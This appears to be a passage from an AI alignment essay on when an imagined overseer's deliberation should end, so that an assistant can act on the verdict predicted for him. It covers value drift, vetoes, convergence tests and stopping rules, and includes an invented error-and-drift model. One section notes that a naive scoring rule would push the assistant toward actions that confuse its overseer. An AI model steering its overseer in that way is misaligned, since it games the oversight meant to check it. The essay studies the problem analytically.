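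Someone can approve every step and still reach a result they would have rejected at the start. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might sensibly plan to stop after five pills. But by then he is a 95% Gandhi, who would be comfortable going down to 90%. If he is always willing to drop another five points, twenty drops can leave him with no reluctance to murder, even though he found each one acceptable.

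A person's sense of what counts as a big change can also shift without any pill. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, a law professor's account of slippery slopes, uses gun control as its example. When there are no restrictions, a ban on all handguns may look like a large step beyond a ban on small, cheap ones. Once the narrow ban is in force, people may also discuss banning all firearms, which makes the total handgun ban the middle option. Hugh could likewise come to accept a successor because a more extreme candidate is also being considered.

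Losses need not compound if every delegate must satisfy the first Hugh as well as the delegate before him. If no delegate may depart from more than 1% of what the first Hugh would endorse, the total loss is at most 1%, however many handovers there are. But the chain can then never move more than 1% away from where it started. An ancient Greek overseer who took slavery for granted would never produce a delegate who condemned it, unless the condemnation fell within that 1%.

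Losses also level off if the delegates regularly recover some of what the chain has lost. Suppose each handover loses 1% of what remains but restores 5% of what is missing, perhaps because each Hugh rereads a long letter from the first one. If x is the share preserved before a handover, the share after it is 0.99x + 0.05(1 − x), so the share falls toward about 83% and no further. A letter might not have that effect, though, since a Hugh who has stopped caring about his mother can read that he once cared and feel nothing.

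### Letting the first Hugh object

Gandhi's best option in the story is to set a limit that later Gandhis can't move. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is arbitrary, but it holds because the original Gandhi chose it, even though the 95% Gandhi would like to make the same kind of promise at 90%.

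A limit is harder to set when nobody can measure the change. *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) applies the story to reflection on values. In it, a version of Armstrong wants to become more altruistic and, after several improvements, has values that struck many readers as absurd. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what reflection mustn't do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the man admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for a rule about which ways of doing that are safe. The commenters also disagreed about which step was bad, with one picking the first and another the last.

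A veto avoids the need for a rule, because the first self can reject the result without knowing where it went wrong. One commenter proposed that the AI treat each change of values as an action, and refuse it if the present person would dislike where it eventually leads. He acknowledged that a committed racist would then never accept non-racist values. As a compromise, he suggested allowing only two or three steps away from the present self, and more later if the improved self agreed. But this lets the improved self raise the limit, as the 95% Gandhi wanted to do.

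Others would let the last self argue his case to the first, and accept the change only if the first is convinced. Somebody asked whether convincing him by hypnosis would count. Gloor, who also wrote in that thread, opposed giving the first self a vote on the conclusion until he had gone through the arguments. Gloor's example was an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to black people because women might be next. The objection is fair, but after fifty years of argument the man is no longer the first self, so Gloor's condition would give the veto to the person the veto was meant to check.

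Arthur could instead compare the verdicts Hugh would reach after a day, a year and fifty years of deliberation. If they agree, Arthur can act with some confidence. If they differ, as they might over the lease, he can tell the real Hugh what the older one concluded and why, and let him decide whether to take that advice. Arthur's estimate of the fifty-year verdict is still the least reliable of the three, and a disagreement doesn't show which Hugh is right.

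Comparison can also catch manipulation that no one in the chain would notice. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advert to show Hugh. Five years later, Hugh decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his life to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to him. But he could have seen thousands of other adverts, and beforehand he had no strong preference among them. If Arthur considers all those possible Hughs, nearly all of them dislike the paperclip outcome, so he can discount the one who doesn't without understanding how the advert worked.

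Using the average works only if manipulation is rare, and Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the good outcome is the rare one. Suppose people slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from Earth's. Across all the atmospheres Arthur considers, most Hughs go mad, and the sane Hugh breathing normal air looks like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore overrule the average when there is evidence that a situation is close to the conditions people are adapted to. The average also doesn't help against drift that affects nearly every Hugh, such as losing his sense of urgency in a comfortable house.

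In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested also checking the chain by running it from different starting people. If ten trillion starting points lead to only a thousand end points, he argued, the process is flawed, because it affects the result more than the starting person does. A commenter replied that a good search often has few satisfactory end points. Both could be right, but about different questions. Hugh and his landlord should end up agreeing about what the roof will cost, but if they also end up wanting the same kind of home, Arthur has probably stopped serving either of them.

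### Letting real people take their time

All these checks compare imagined people, but the real Hugh could instead do the reflecting over the years while Arthur keeps his options open. Christiano leans this way. In a comment on *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, he wrote that he would be happy if AI gave people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" while preserving their options. He doesn't see alignment as a substitute for people deciding how they want to develop, and every proposal he had seen to replace ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to him.

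The chain and this alternative recommend much the same behaviour at first, since nearly any later Hugh would want to have been kept safe and given choices. For the lease, Arthur might offer the landlord £40 more a month for the right to leave after two years. That costs £960 by the time Hugh has to decide, and the decision will be made by the Hugh who is living there then. If the landlord refuses, Arthur has to give up either the flat or the freedom to leave, and waiting won't preserve both.

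On a larger scale, people who stop to think may lose out to people who don't. Christiano would have AI systems compete on their users' behalf, earning money and defending them, so that people could think slowly without falling behind. He first imagined ordinary people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but later conceded that this might not be realistic if they had to finish before settling space. The AI's protection also wouldn't shut out persuasion, because people need to talk to one another to think well, and anyone who talks to Hugh can try to manipulate him.

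Christiano shares some of the fear that people would think worse without competition. He guessed that humanity might lose 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. Wei Dai thought the total loss was easily more than half, though neither estimate is based on data.

Christiano's main worry here is that people will lock in a poor view before they have outgrown it. Hugh might become certain of something in his third year and order Arthur to ignore every later Hugh who disagrees. Christiano is inclined to restrict some binding commitments of this kind, even when people want to make them. But Gandhi's oath is also a binding commitment, and a person making one may find it hard to tell whether he is protecting his values or his mistakes.

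## Who or what should end the deliberation?

Gandhi's limit of five pills works because he sets it before any pill has changed him. The designers of an imagined deliberation can likewise fix its length in advance. Or they can let Hugh say when he has finished, or have him continue until more thought wouldn't change his answer. He will probably give the same verdict under any of these rules on an easy question, but he may not on the ten-year lease, because he could change his mind long after he seemed to have settled it.

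Computer scientists use similar rules to decide how long a program should search for an answer, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) states them formally. Under one rule, each step carries a penalty, and the program stops when the next step isn't worth its penalty. Under another, the program has a fixed limit on total computation and can take only steps that fit within what remains. Under the strictest, it has to continue until its record of work proves the answer correct, however much computation that takes. Hugh's situation differs because imagined thinking uses no resources, and nobody knows what a proof about his values would look like.

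### A fixed budget

A fixed time limit is the easiest rule to write down. If Hugh gets thirty days, he writes his verdict on the last evening, so Arthur always has a verdict to predict. The rule also limits how long the slower kinds of drift can affect Hugh.

A fixed thirty-day limit gives every question the same amount of time, but Hugh needs a minute to choose a day for the cleaner and perhaps a year to decide whether his mother should move in with him. Time may also run out at a bad moment. Suppose he has favoured signing the lease all month and notices on day 29 that his main argument is circular. By the next evening he no longer trusts his old verdict and hasn't reached a new one.

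Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, describe what a method of reasoning needs if someone may interrupt it at any time. It should always have an answer ready, which should improve steadily with time and eventually approach the ideal one, and stopping slightly earlier should make the answer only slightly worse. Hugh could imitate such a method by writing down a provisional verdict every evening. But he can't guarantee steady improvement, because someone halfway through a hard argument about ethics may hold worse views than before starting it.

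Knowing the deadline may affect him too. If he is behind, he will hurry. If he finishes on day four, he has 26 days left and may reopen questions he had already answered well, as some language models did when they reasoned for too long about an apple and an orange. Hiding the deadline would prevent this, but then he would not know whether he had time for a three-week investigation.

### Letting the overseer decide

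In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor distinguishes a reflection environment (the options a person has) from a reflection strategy (how the person uses them). His favourite environment is something like a mansion by a lake, with a very capable AI adviser that can simulate conversations and run experiments in virtual reality. The person decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop reflecting, so Hugh can spend a minute on the question about the cleaner and a year on the one about his mother.

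How long the overseer deliberates will depend on his strategy as well as on the question. Gloor describes strategies ranging from conservative to open-minded. A conservative person guards existing opinions against change, and at the extreme has nothing left to gain from reflection. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and puts off forming convictions.

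An open-minded Hugh may never finish deliberating if he waits for evidence to settle which moral view he should adopt. Gloor points out that open-minded reflection has to become more conservative as it nears its end, or it can't produce a result. He thinks there probably isn't one correct moral view. If there were, the time to become more conservative would be obvious, because Hugh could commit to that view once he knew enough to see that it was correct. Gloor compares choosing a moral view to wanting to be athletically fit, which can mean having a marathon runner's body or a sprinter's. A person can study both sports for years without finding out which is real fitness, and at some point has to pick one and train for it.

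A conservative Hugh may stop too early. If he suspects that more thought would weaken his conviction that he must look after his mother, he can protect it by declaring himself finished after an hour. This is a failure if the conviction rests on a mistake, but Gloor argues that stopping early can be sensible. People have lived with ordinary moral questions all their lives but have never designed a long programme of experiments on their own minds, so they may reasonably trust their judgment more on the moral questions. Gloor thinks either extreme is a bad idea for most people and no point in between is right for everyone.

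People also stop deliberating because they have found something good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes a traveller who wants a three-star hotel room with breakfast, under $150 and within five miles of a conference. She books the first one that meets her conditions. She may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away, then book a mediocre one at the top of her price range, and she would probably regret this if she saw the two side by side. Her method is still reasonable because it saves her a lot of searching. An imagined Hugh has no effort to save, so he doesn't have this reason to settle for something good enough, but he will probably still have the habit.

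If Hugh has drifted by the time he declares himself finished, nothing in this rule lets the original Hugh object.

### If no answer comes

If designers let Hugh decide when to stop, they also have to tell Arthur what to do if Hugh never stops. This is difficult because Arthur compares many actions, and Hugh may finish rating some of them but not others.

Suppose Hugh always finishes thinking about action A and rates it 0.7. Action B is so confusing that he finishes only one time in ten, but when he does, he rates it 0.9. If Arthur ignores the unfinished cases, B looks better than A, and Arthur will tend to choose actions that confuse his overseer. If Arthur counts every unfinished case as 0, B's average falls to 0.09, which solves that problem. But a good, complicated plan that Hugh would rate 0.95 and finishes considering half the time would then average 0.475, which is below A's 0.7, so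 Arthur would now favour actions that are simple to judge.

It would be better for Hugh to write a provisional verdict every evening, so that Arthur can predict the latest one even if Hugh never calls it final. If there is no provisional verdict, Arthur can ask the real Hugh or choose an action that the real Hugh can easily undo. H, the thinker with the unlimited computer, has a worse version of the same problem, because a time limit on his programs wouldn't stop him from putting off the answer himself.

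### Waiting for convergence

Discussing his 2012 proposal, Christiano said he would let reflection continue "long enough that we expect it to have converged adequately". He liked this because the designers only have to predict what will happen as people reflect, which doesn't require a theory of how people's minds work. The "we" are people outside the deliberation who make their forecast before it begins, so in practice his version amounts to choosing a very generous fixed length. A convergence test in the stricter sense would run during the deliberation and end it once Hugh's answer had settled.

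A useful test for ending deliberation has to depend on how likely Hugh is to change his verdict, not on how much he expects his confidence to change. Suppose he thinks it 70% likely that he should sign the lease. If he reasons well, he can't expect tomorrow's thinking to raise or lower that figure on average, because he would then have reason to change it today. The average change he expects is therefore always zero, even when he has two chances in three of moving to 95% by the weekend and one chance in three of falling to 20%. The usual evidence for how likely he is to change his verdict is how long it has stayed the same.

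*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for simulated juries of language models. A trial ends after three voting rounds in a row (36 turns of argument) in which no juror changes their vote, and in any case after 150 turns. The paper treats a hung jury as a genuine impasse because the jurors still had time left, but 36 turns without a changed vote are weak evidence about what another hundred would have done. The jurors' attitude also affected when the rule took effect. Instructing jurors based on Meta's Llama-4-Scout to be open-minded tripled how often they changed their votes, and their deliberations became the longest in the study, at 72 turns on average. The same instruction had no effect on jurors based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With only three trials per condition, these results are hints at best, but they fit Gloor's account, in which a conservative Hugh would pass a convergence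 test very early.

Hugh's verdict may still change after a period of stability. Suppose he has a 1% chance each day of thinking of something that would change it. On average he would change his mind within about a hundred days, but he would have a 74% chance of getting through any thirty days without a change. The chance of seeing no change falls below 5% only after roughly 300 days. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a change that comes about once in ten years would take thirty years of observation. A convergence test therefore can't rule out changes that are slow compared with the time Hugh has already spent.

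Hugh's views may also stop changing because he has become attached to them. Gloor mentions a model in which a person grows more attached to their principles each time their views fit together. If Hugh works this way, he settles his views on the lease in the first week, becomes fonder of them, and holds them more firmly the next time he checks. By the third month, an argument that would have moved him in the first week has no effect. His verdict is now very stable, but only because he heard some arguments before others.

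Hugh can also settle on a bad answer, as when the box replied to every question with the same "virus". Philosophers have studied a milder version of this problem with computer models of reflective equilibrium. In this method, a person starts with some moral judgments, looks for a theory that accounts for them, and adjusts the judgments and the theory to each other until they fit (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this into a formal model in which a simulated agent revises its judgments and its theory in turn. The agent tries to balance staying faithful to its original judgments, accounting for its current ones, and having a simple, systematic theory.

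According to *computational philosophy projects*, a page about the model by the research group DebateLab@KIT, the agent always reaches a point where it stops revising. But the researchers define a full equilibrium separately, as an ideal state in which, roughly, the theory fully accounts for the judgments. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* simulated four versions of the model and found that rather few of the stopping points were full equilibria. The agents are far simpler than a person, but they show that a reasoner can be certain to stop revising and still usually stop short of the ideal.

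Someone also has to judge whether Hugh has converged. If Hugh does it himself, the test becomes self-ended deliberation. If another copy of Hugh does it, the copy will probably share his blind spots. Arthur could do it by predicting whether Hugh's verdict would change with more time, but he may have no idea what Hugh would conclude in year fifty or year a hundred. His best guess for both might then be the verdict he predicts for year one, so his predictions would agree even if Hugh's verdict would in fact change.

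Deliberation about a factual question can sometimes end before the exact answer is known. Horvitz and Breese mention programs that keep an upper and a lower limit on an unknown quantity and bring the limits closer together over time. If Hugh knows that the roof will cost between £4,000 and £9,000, and he would decline the lease even at £4,000, he can stop, because no later estimate would change his verdict. Nobody knows how to set similar limits on how his values might change.

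### What another day of thought is worth

Decision theory's general rule is that someone should stop thinking when the drawbacks of more thought would outweigh its benefits. Only the benefits apply to an imagined deliberation.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, in expectation, free information never makes a decision worse. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* traces the argument to earlier writers, including Leonard Savage, who noted that "the person is free to ignore the observation". If a surveyor offers someone a free report on their roof, the worst that should happen is that they read it and do what they were going to do anyway. Time to think is useful for the same reason, so Good's result seems to support an idealized deliberation with no end.

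Wheeler also sets out what Good's result assumes. The person must be certain to choose the best option by their own standards, must update their beliefs correctly, and must keep the same preferences throughout. Drift violates the last assumption. Savage's argument depends on Hugh being free to ignore the outcome of the deliberation, but if his preferences drift during fifty years in a quiet house, he won't ignore what happened to him there, because by then he will agree with it.

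Wheeler discusses another exception, in which learning more can leave someone worse off because other people know about it. In a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, two players each get a payoff of 2 if neither knows which of two situations they are in. If one player learns the situation and the other knows that she has, she gets at most 1.5, because the other player changes his move to protect himself. Similarly, a landlord might refuse to bargain with Arthur if he knew that Arthur acted on fifty years of Hugh's thinking, even though that thinking is only imagined.

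The other part of the theory accounts for the time that thinking takes. *Selecting Computations* (2012) credits a 1968 paper by Matheson with the idea that choosing what to think about is itself a decision. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea from the late 1980s and used it to control a program's search in the board game Othello. On their account, the value of a piece of thinking is the improvement it is expected to make in the final decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. Researchers still use the idea. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), for instance, applies it to AI agents that operate computer programs through the screen, where reasoning, looking things up and checking results all cause delay.

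*Learning to select computations* (2017) models the question of when to stop as a simple formal problem. An agent predicts which of two outcomes is right, gaining 1 if correct and losing 1 if not. Each step of thought slightly reduces the agent's total payoff and gives one piece of evidence for one outcome or the other. If the evidence so far is α−1 pieces for the first outcome and β−1 for the second, the probability of the first is α/(α+β).

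Before any thought, the agent can only guess, and its expected score is 0. After one piece of evidence, it is right with probability 2/3, so its expected score is 1/3. A second piece has a 2/3 chance of agreeing with the first, which raises the expected score to 1/2. Otherwise it cancels the first out, and the expected score falls to 0. The average is still 1/3, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would stop. But after a tie, a third piece would raise the expected score from 0 to 1/5. An agent that plans to continue after a tie therefore has an expected score of 0.4 before any penalty for gathering evidence, and the second piece is worth getting if the penalty per piece is less than 0.05.

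Hugh may correctly judge that one more day would be wasted but another month would be worthwhile, for instance if he needs three weeks to learn something before it helps him. A convergence test that looks only at the next day would then end his deliberation too early. This is a smaller version of the pause discussed in the previous section.

### An illustrative model of error and drift

An imagined deliberation takes no real time, so apart from other people's reactions, the only possible drawback of making it longer is that the extra thinking could make the verdict worse. A simple model with invented numbers can show how that would limit the length.

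Suppose that a snap verdict has a 40% chance of being wrong by Hugh's own standards, and that this chance shrinks by about 63% with every ten days of thought. Suppose also that each day adds 0.0004 to the chance that he has drifted, or about 15% over a year. The total error after t days is then

a·e^(−t/τ) + b·t, with a = 0.4, τ = 10 days and b = 0.0004 per day.

The best time to stop is when another day removes as much error as it adds, which is when (a/τ)·e^(−t/τ) = b. Solving for t gives t = τ·ln(a/(bτ)). Here that is 10·ln(100), or about 46 days. If drift is ten times faster, the best length is 10·ln(10), or about 23 days.

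Horvitz and Breese solved the same equation for a doctor who has to choose a treatment while the patient gets worse. In their version, the value of an answer after t seconds of thinking is 1 − e^(−kt), and each second of delay reduces the net value by c. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds. Doubling c reduces this to 2.23 seconds and lowers the net value of thinking from 0.23 to 0.02. Replacing the patient's decline with Hugh's drift gives the model above.

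| Length of deliberation | Total error if drift adds 0.0004 a day | Total error if drift adds 0.004 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 10 days | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 23 days | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 46 days | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 90 days | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 year | 0.15 | above 1, where the model stops making sense |

With slow drift, stopping too early is worse than stopping too late. Stopping thirty days before the best time adds about 0.065 to the error, while stopping thirty days after adds only 0.008. With fast drift the difference is smaller, and deliberating for ten days is about as bad as deliberating for 46.

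Harder questions need more time, but only up to a point. At the slower drift rate, the best length rises to about 230 days if errors shrink over 100 days instead of ten. If they shrink over 1,000 days, Hugh would do best to answer at once, because even on the first day he drifts as fast as he learns. No question justifies deliberating for longer than a/(b·e), where e is about 2.718. This limit is 368 days at the slower drift rate, 37 days at the faster one, and a little over seven years at the 2% a year used earlier as a placeholder. Fifty years could be the best length for some question only if drift stayed below about 0.3% a year.

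These results depend on the shape of the error curve as well as on the numbers. Horvitz and Breese also consider reasoning that improves quickly at first and then very slowly. If Hugh's error is 0.4 after one day and falls in proportion to 1/t, the best length is 32 days at the slower drift rate and ten days at ten times that rate. The real risk of drift may also vary from day to day.

### Why nobody can measure the drift rate

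The model is useful mainly because it shows that the drift rate matters, but nobody knows that rate. Drift this slow would be hard to detect in an experiment lasting a few weeks. If a thousand volunteers reflected for thirty days, about twelve would drift at a rate of 0.0004 a day, and about one at a tenth of that rate. Researchers might just be able to tell the two rates apart, but they would also have to determine which volunteers had drifted and which had learned something.

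That depends on whose standards the researchers use, and the tests for drift failed whether they used the earlier self's standards or the later self's. The dissatisfaction measure in *Constructive Alignment*, for instance, uses the later preferences, so a contented fanatic would score very well on it.

Researchers could also run an AI imitation of a person through the same reflection several times from the same starting point and see how far apart the results are. This isn't possible with a real person. Like the average over many possible Hughs, the comparison would miss any influence that pulls every run the same way. An imitation may also drift for reasons unrelated to Hugh.

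### Deciding how long to decide

Even if someone could measure everything in the model, choosing how long to deliberate would itself take thought, and Hugh, or whoever makes the choice, would also have to decide how long to spend on it.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with a puzzle from Savage about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires this person to work out the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without running into paradox. Lipman's own example is a choice between a sure $100 and a gamble that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The person could take the $100, gamble, or try to find out whether the number is prime. But they may not know how hard that would be, so they could first buy a book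 on methods for testing primes, and before that they could consider which book to buy.

Lipman shows that this regress doesn't make the problem meaningless. He treats each round as adding options to a list, to deal with the uncertainty that the previous options introduced. If the list continues far enough, possibly beyond any ordinary infinite sequence, adding another round changes nothing. The complete list then includes every way of thinking about the problem and every way of thinking about those ways. The person picks whatever looks best to them. They don't have to go through the list, which exists only to help an economist predict what they will do.

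Thorstad doubts that this describes the choices people really face. Each level takes much more effort to think about than the one before, and further levels soon add little, so people, whose minds are limited, rarely go beyond the first few. He also cites a result by the economist Philippe Mongin that this kind of problem has a solution only if the person's method of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the evidence. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) starts from the fact that people do stop at some finite level in daily life, and examines what makes it rational to stop there.

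Horvitz and Breese offer a practical way to avoid an endless regress of deciding how long to spend deciding. In their medical example, working out how long to think takes 0.01 seconds and the thinking itself takes about nine seconds, so optimizing that first calculation would save almost nothing. Their method works because someone had already measured the rates in the formula. Hugh's designers have no such rates, so most of their work lies in working out how long the deliberation should last.

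An imagined Hugh could go up as many levels of the regress as he liked without using any of our time, but he could drift along the way. The people who build Arthur think in real time, and thinking takes time from their other work, so Russell and Wefald's reasoning applies to them in its ordinary form. They can spend a few weeks choosing a stopping rule and revise it after seeing how Arthur behaves. The regress ends with them because they run out of time.

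### Self-ended deliberation with a ceiling

Combining these rules offsets some of their faults. In the simplest combination, Hugh finishes whenever he likes, but no later than a fixed date. The simulated juries worked in a similar way, with a limit of 150 turns and a test that usually ended the trial much sooner.

In the model, the best length depends on how quickly Hugh's errors shrink, which varies by question. He can judge that better than anyone who has to set one number for all questions. The longest sensible length depends on how fast he drifts, which he is badly placed to judge. So Hugh could choose the length for each question, up to a ceiling based on the risk of drift. With the invented numbers, if his errors shrink over one, ten or 100 days, he would ideally stop after about 7, 46 or 230 days, respectively. A one-year ceiling would allow all three and still stop him from spending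 ten thousand years on the lease.

The imagined Hugh should be able to shorten his time limit as he deliberates but not extend it, for the same reason that the 95% Gandhi shouldn't be able to renegotiate his oath. If more time would help, the real Hugh can grant it after reading a summary of what the imagined one has found so far.

A maximum length doesn't prevent Hugh from stopping early to protect a conviction. Designers could add a minimum, perhaps a day, or require him to write down the strongest objection to his verdict before he finishes, but neither would force him to take objections seriously.

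When Hugh reaches the ceiling without an answer, Arthur can use Hugh's last provisional verdict, but it would be wrong to treat it like a finished one. If the verdict has wavered for a year, the question is either close or has no settled answer for Hugh to find, and in both cases Arthur has good reason to act cautiously and ask the real Hugh. If many deliberations end this way, the ceiling may be too low for the questions Arthur is asking, or Hugh may be the wrong person to answer them.
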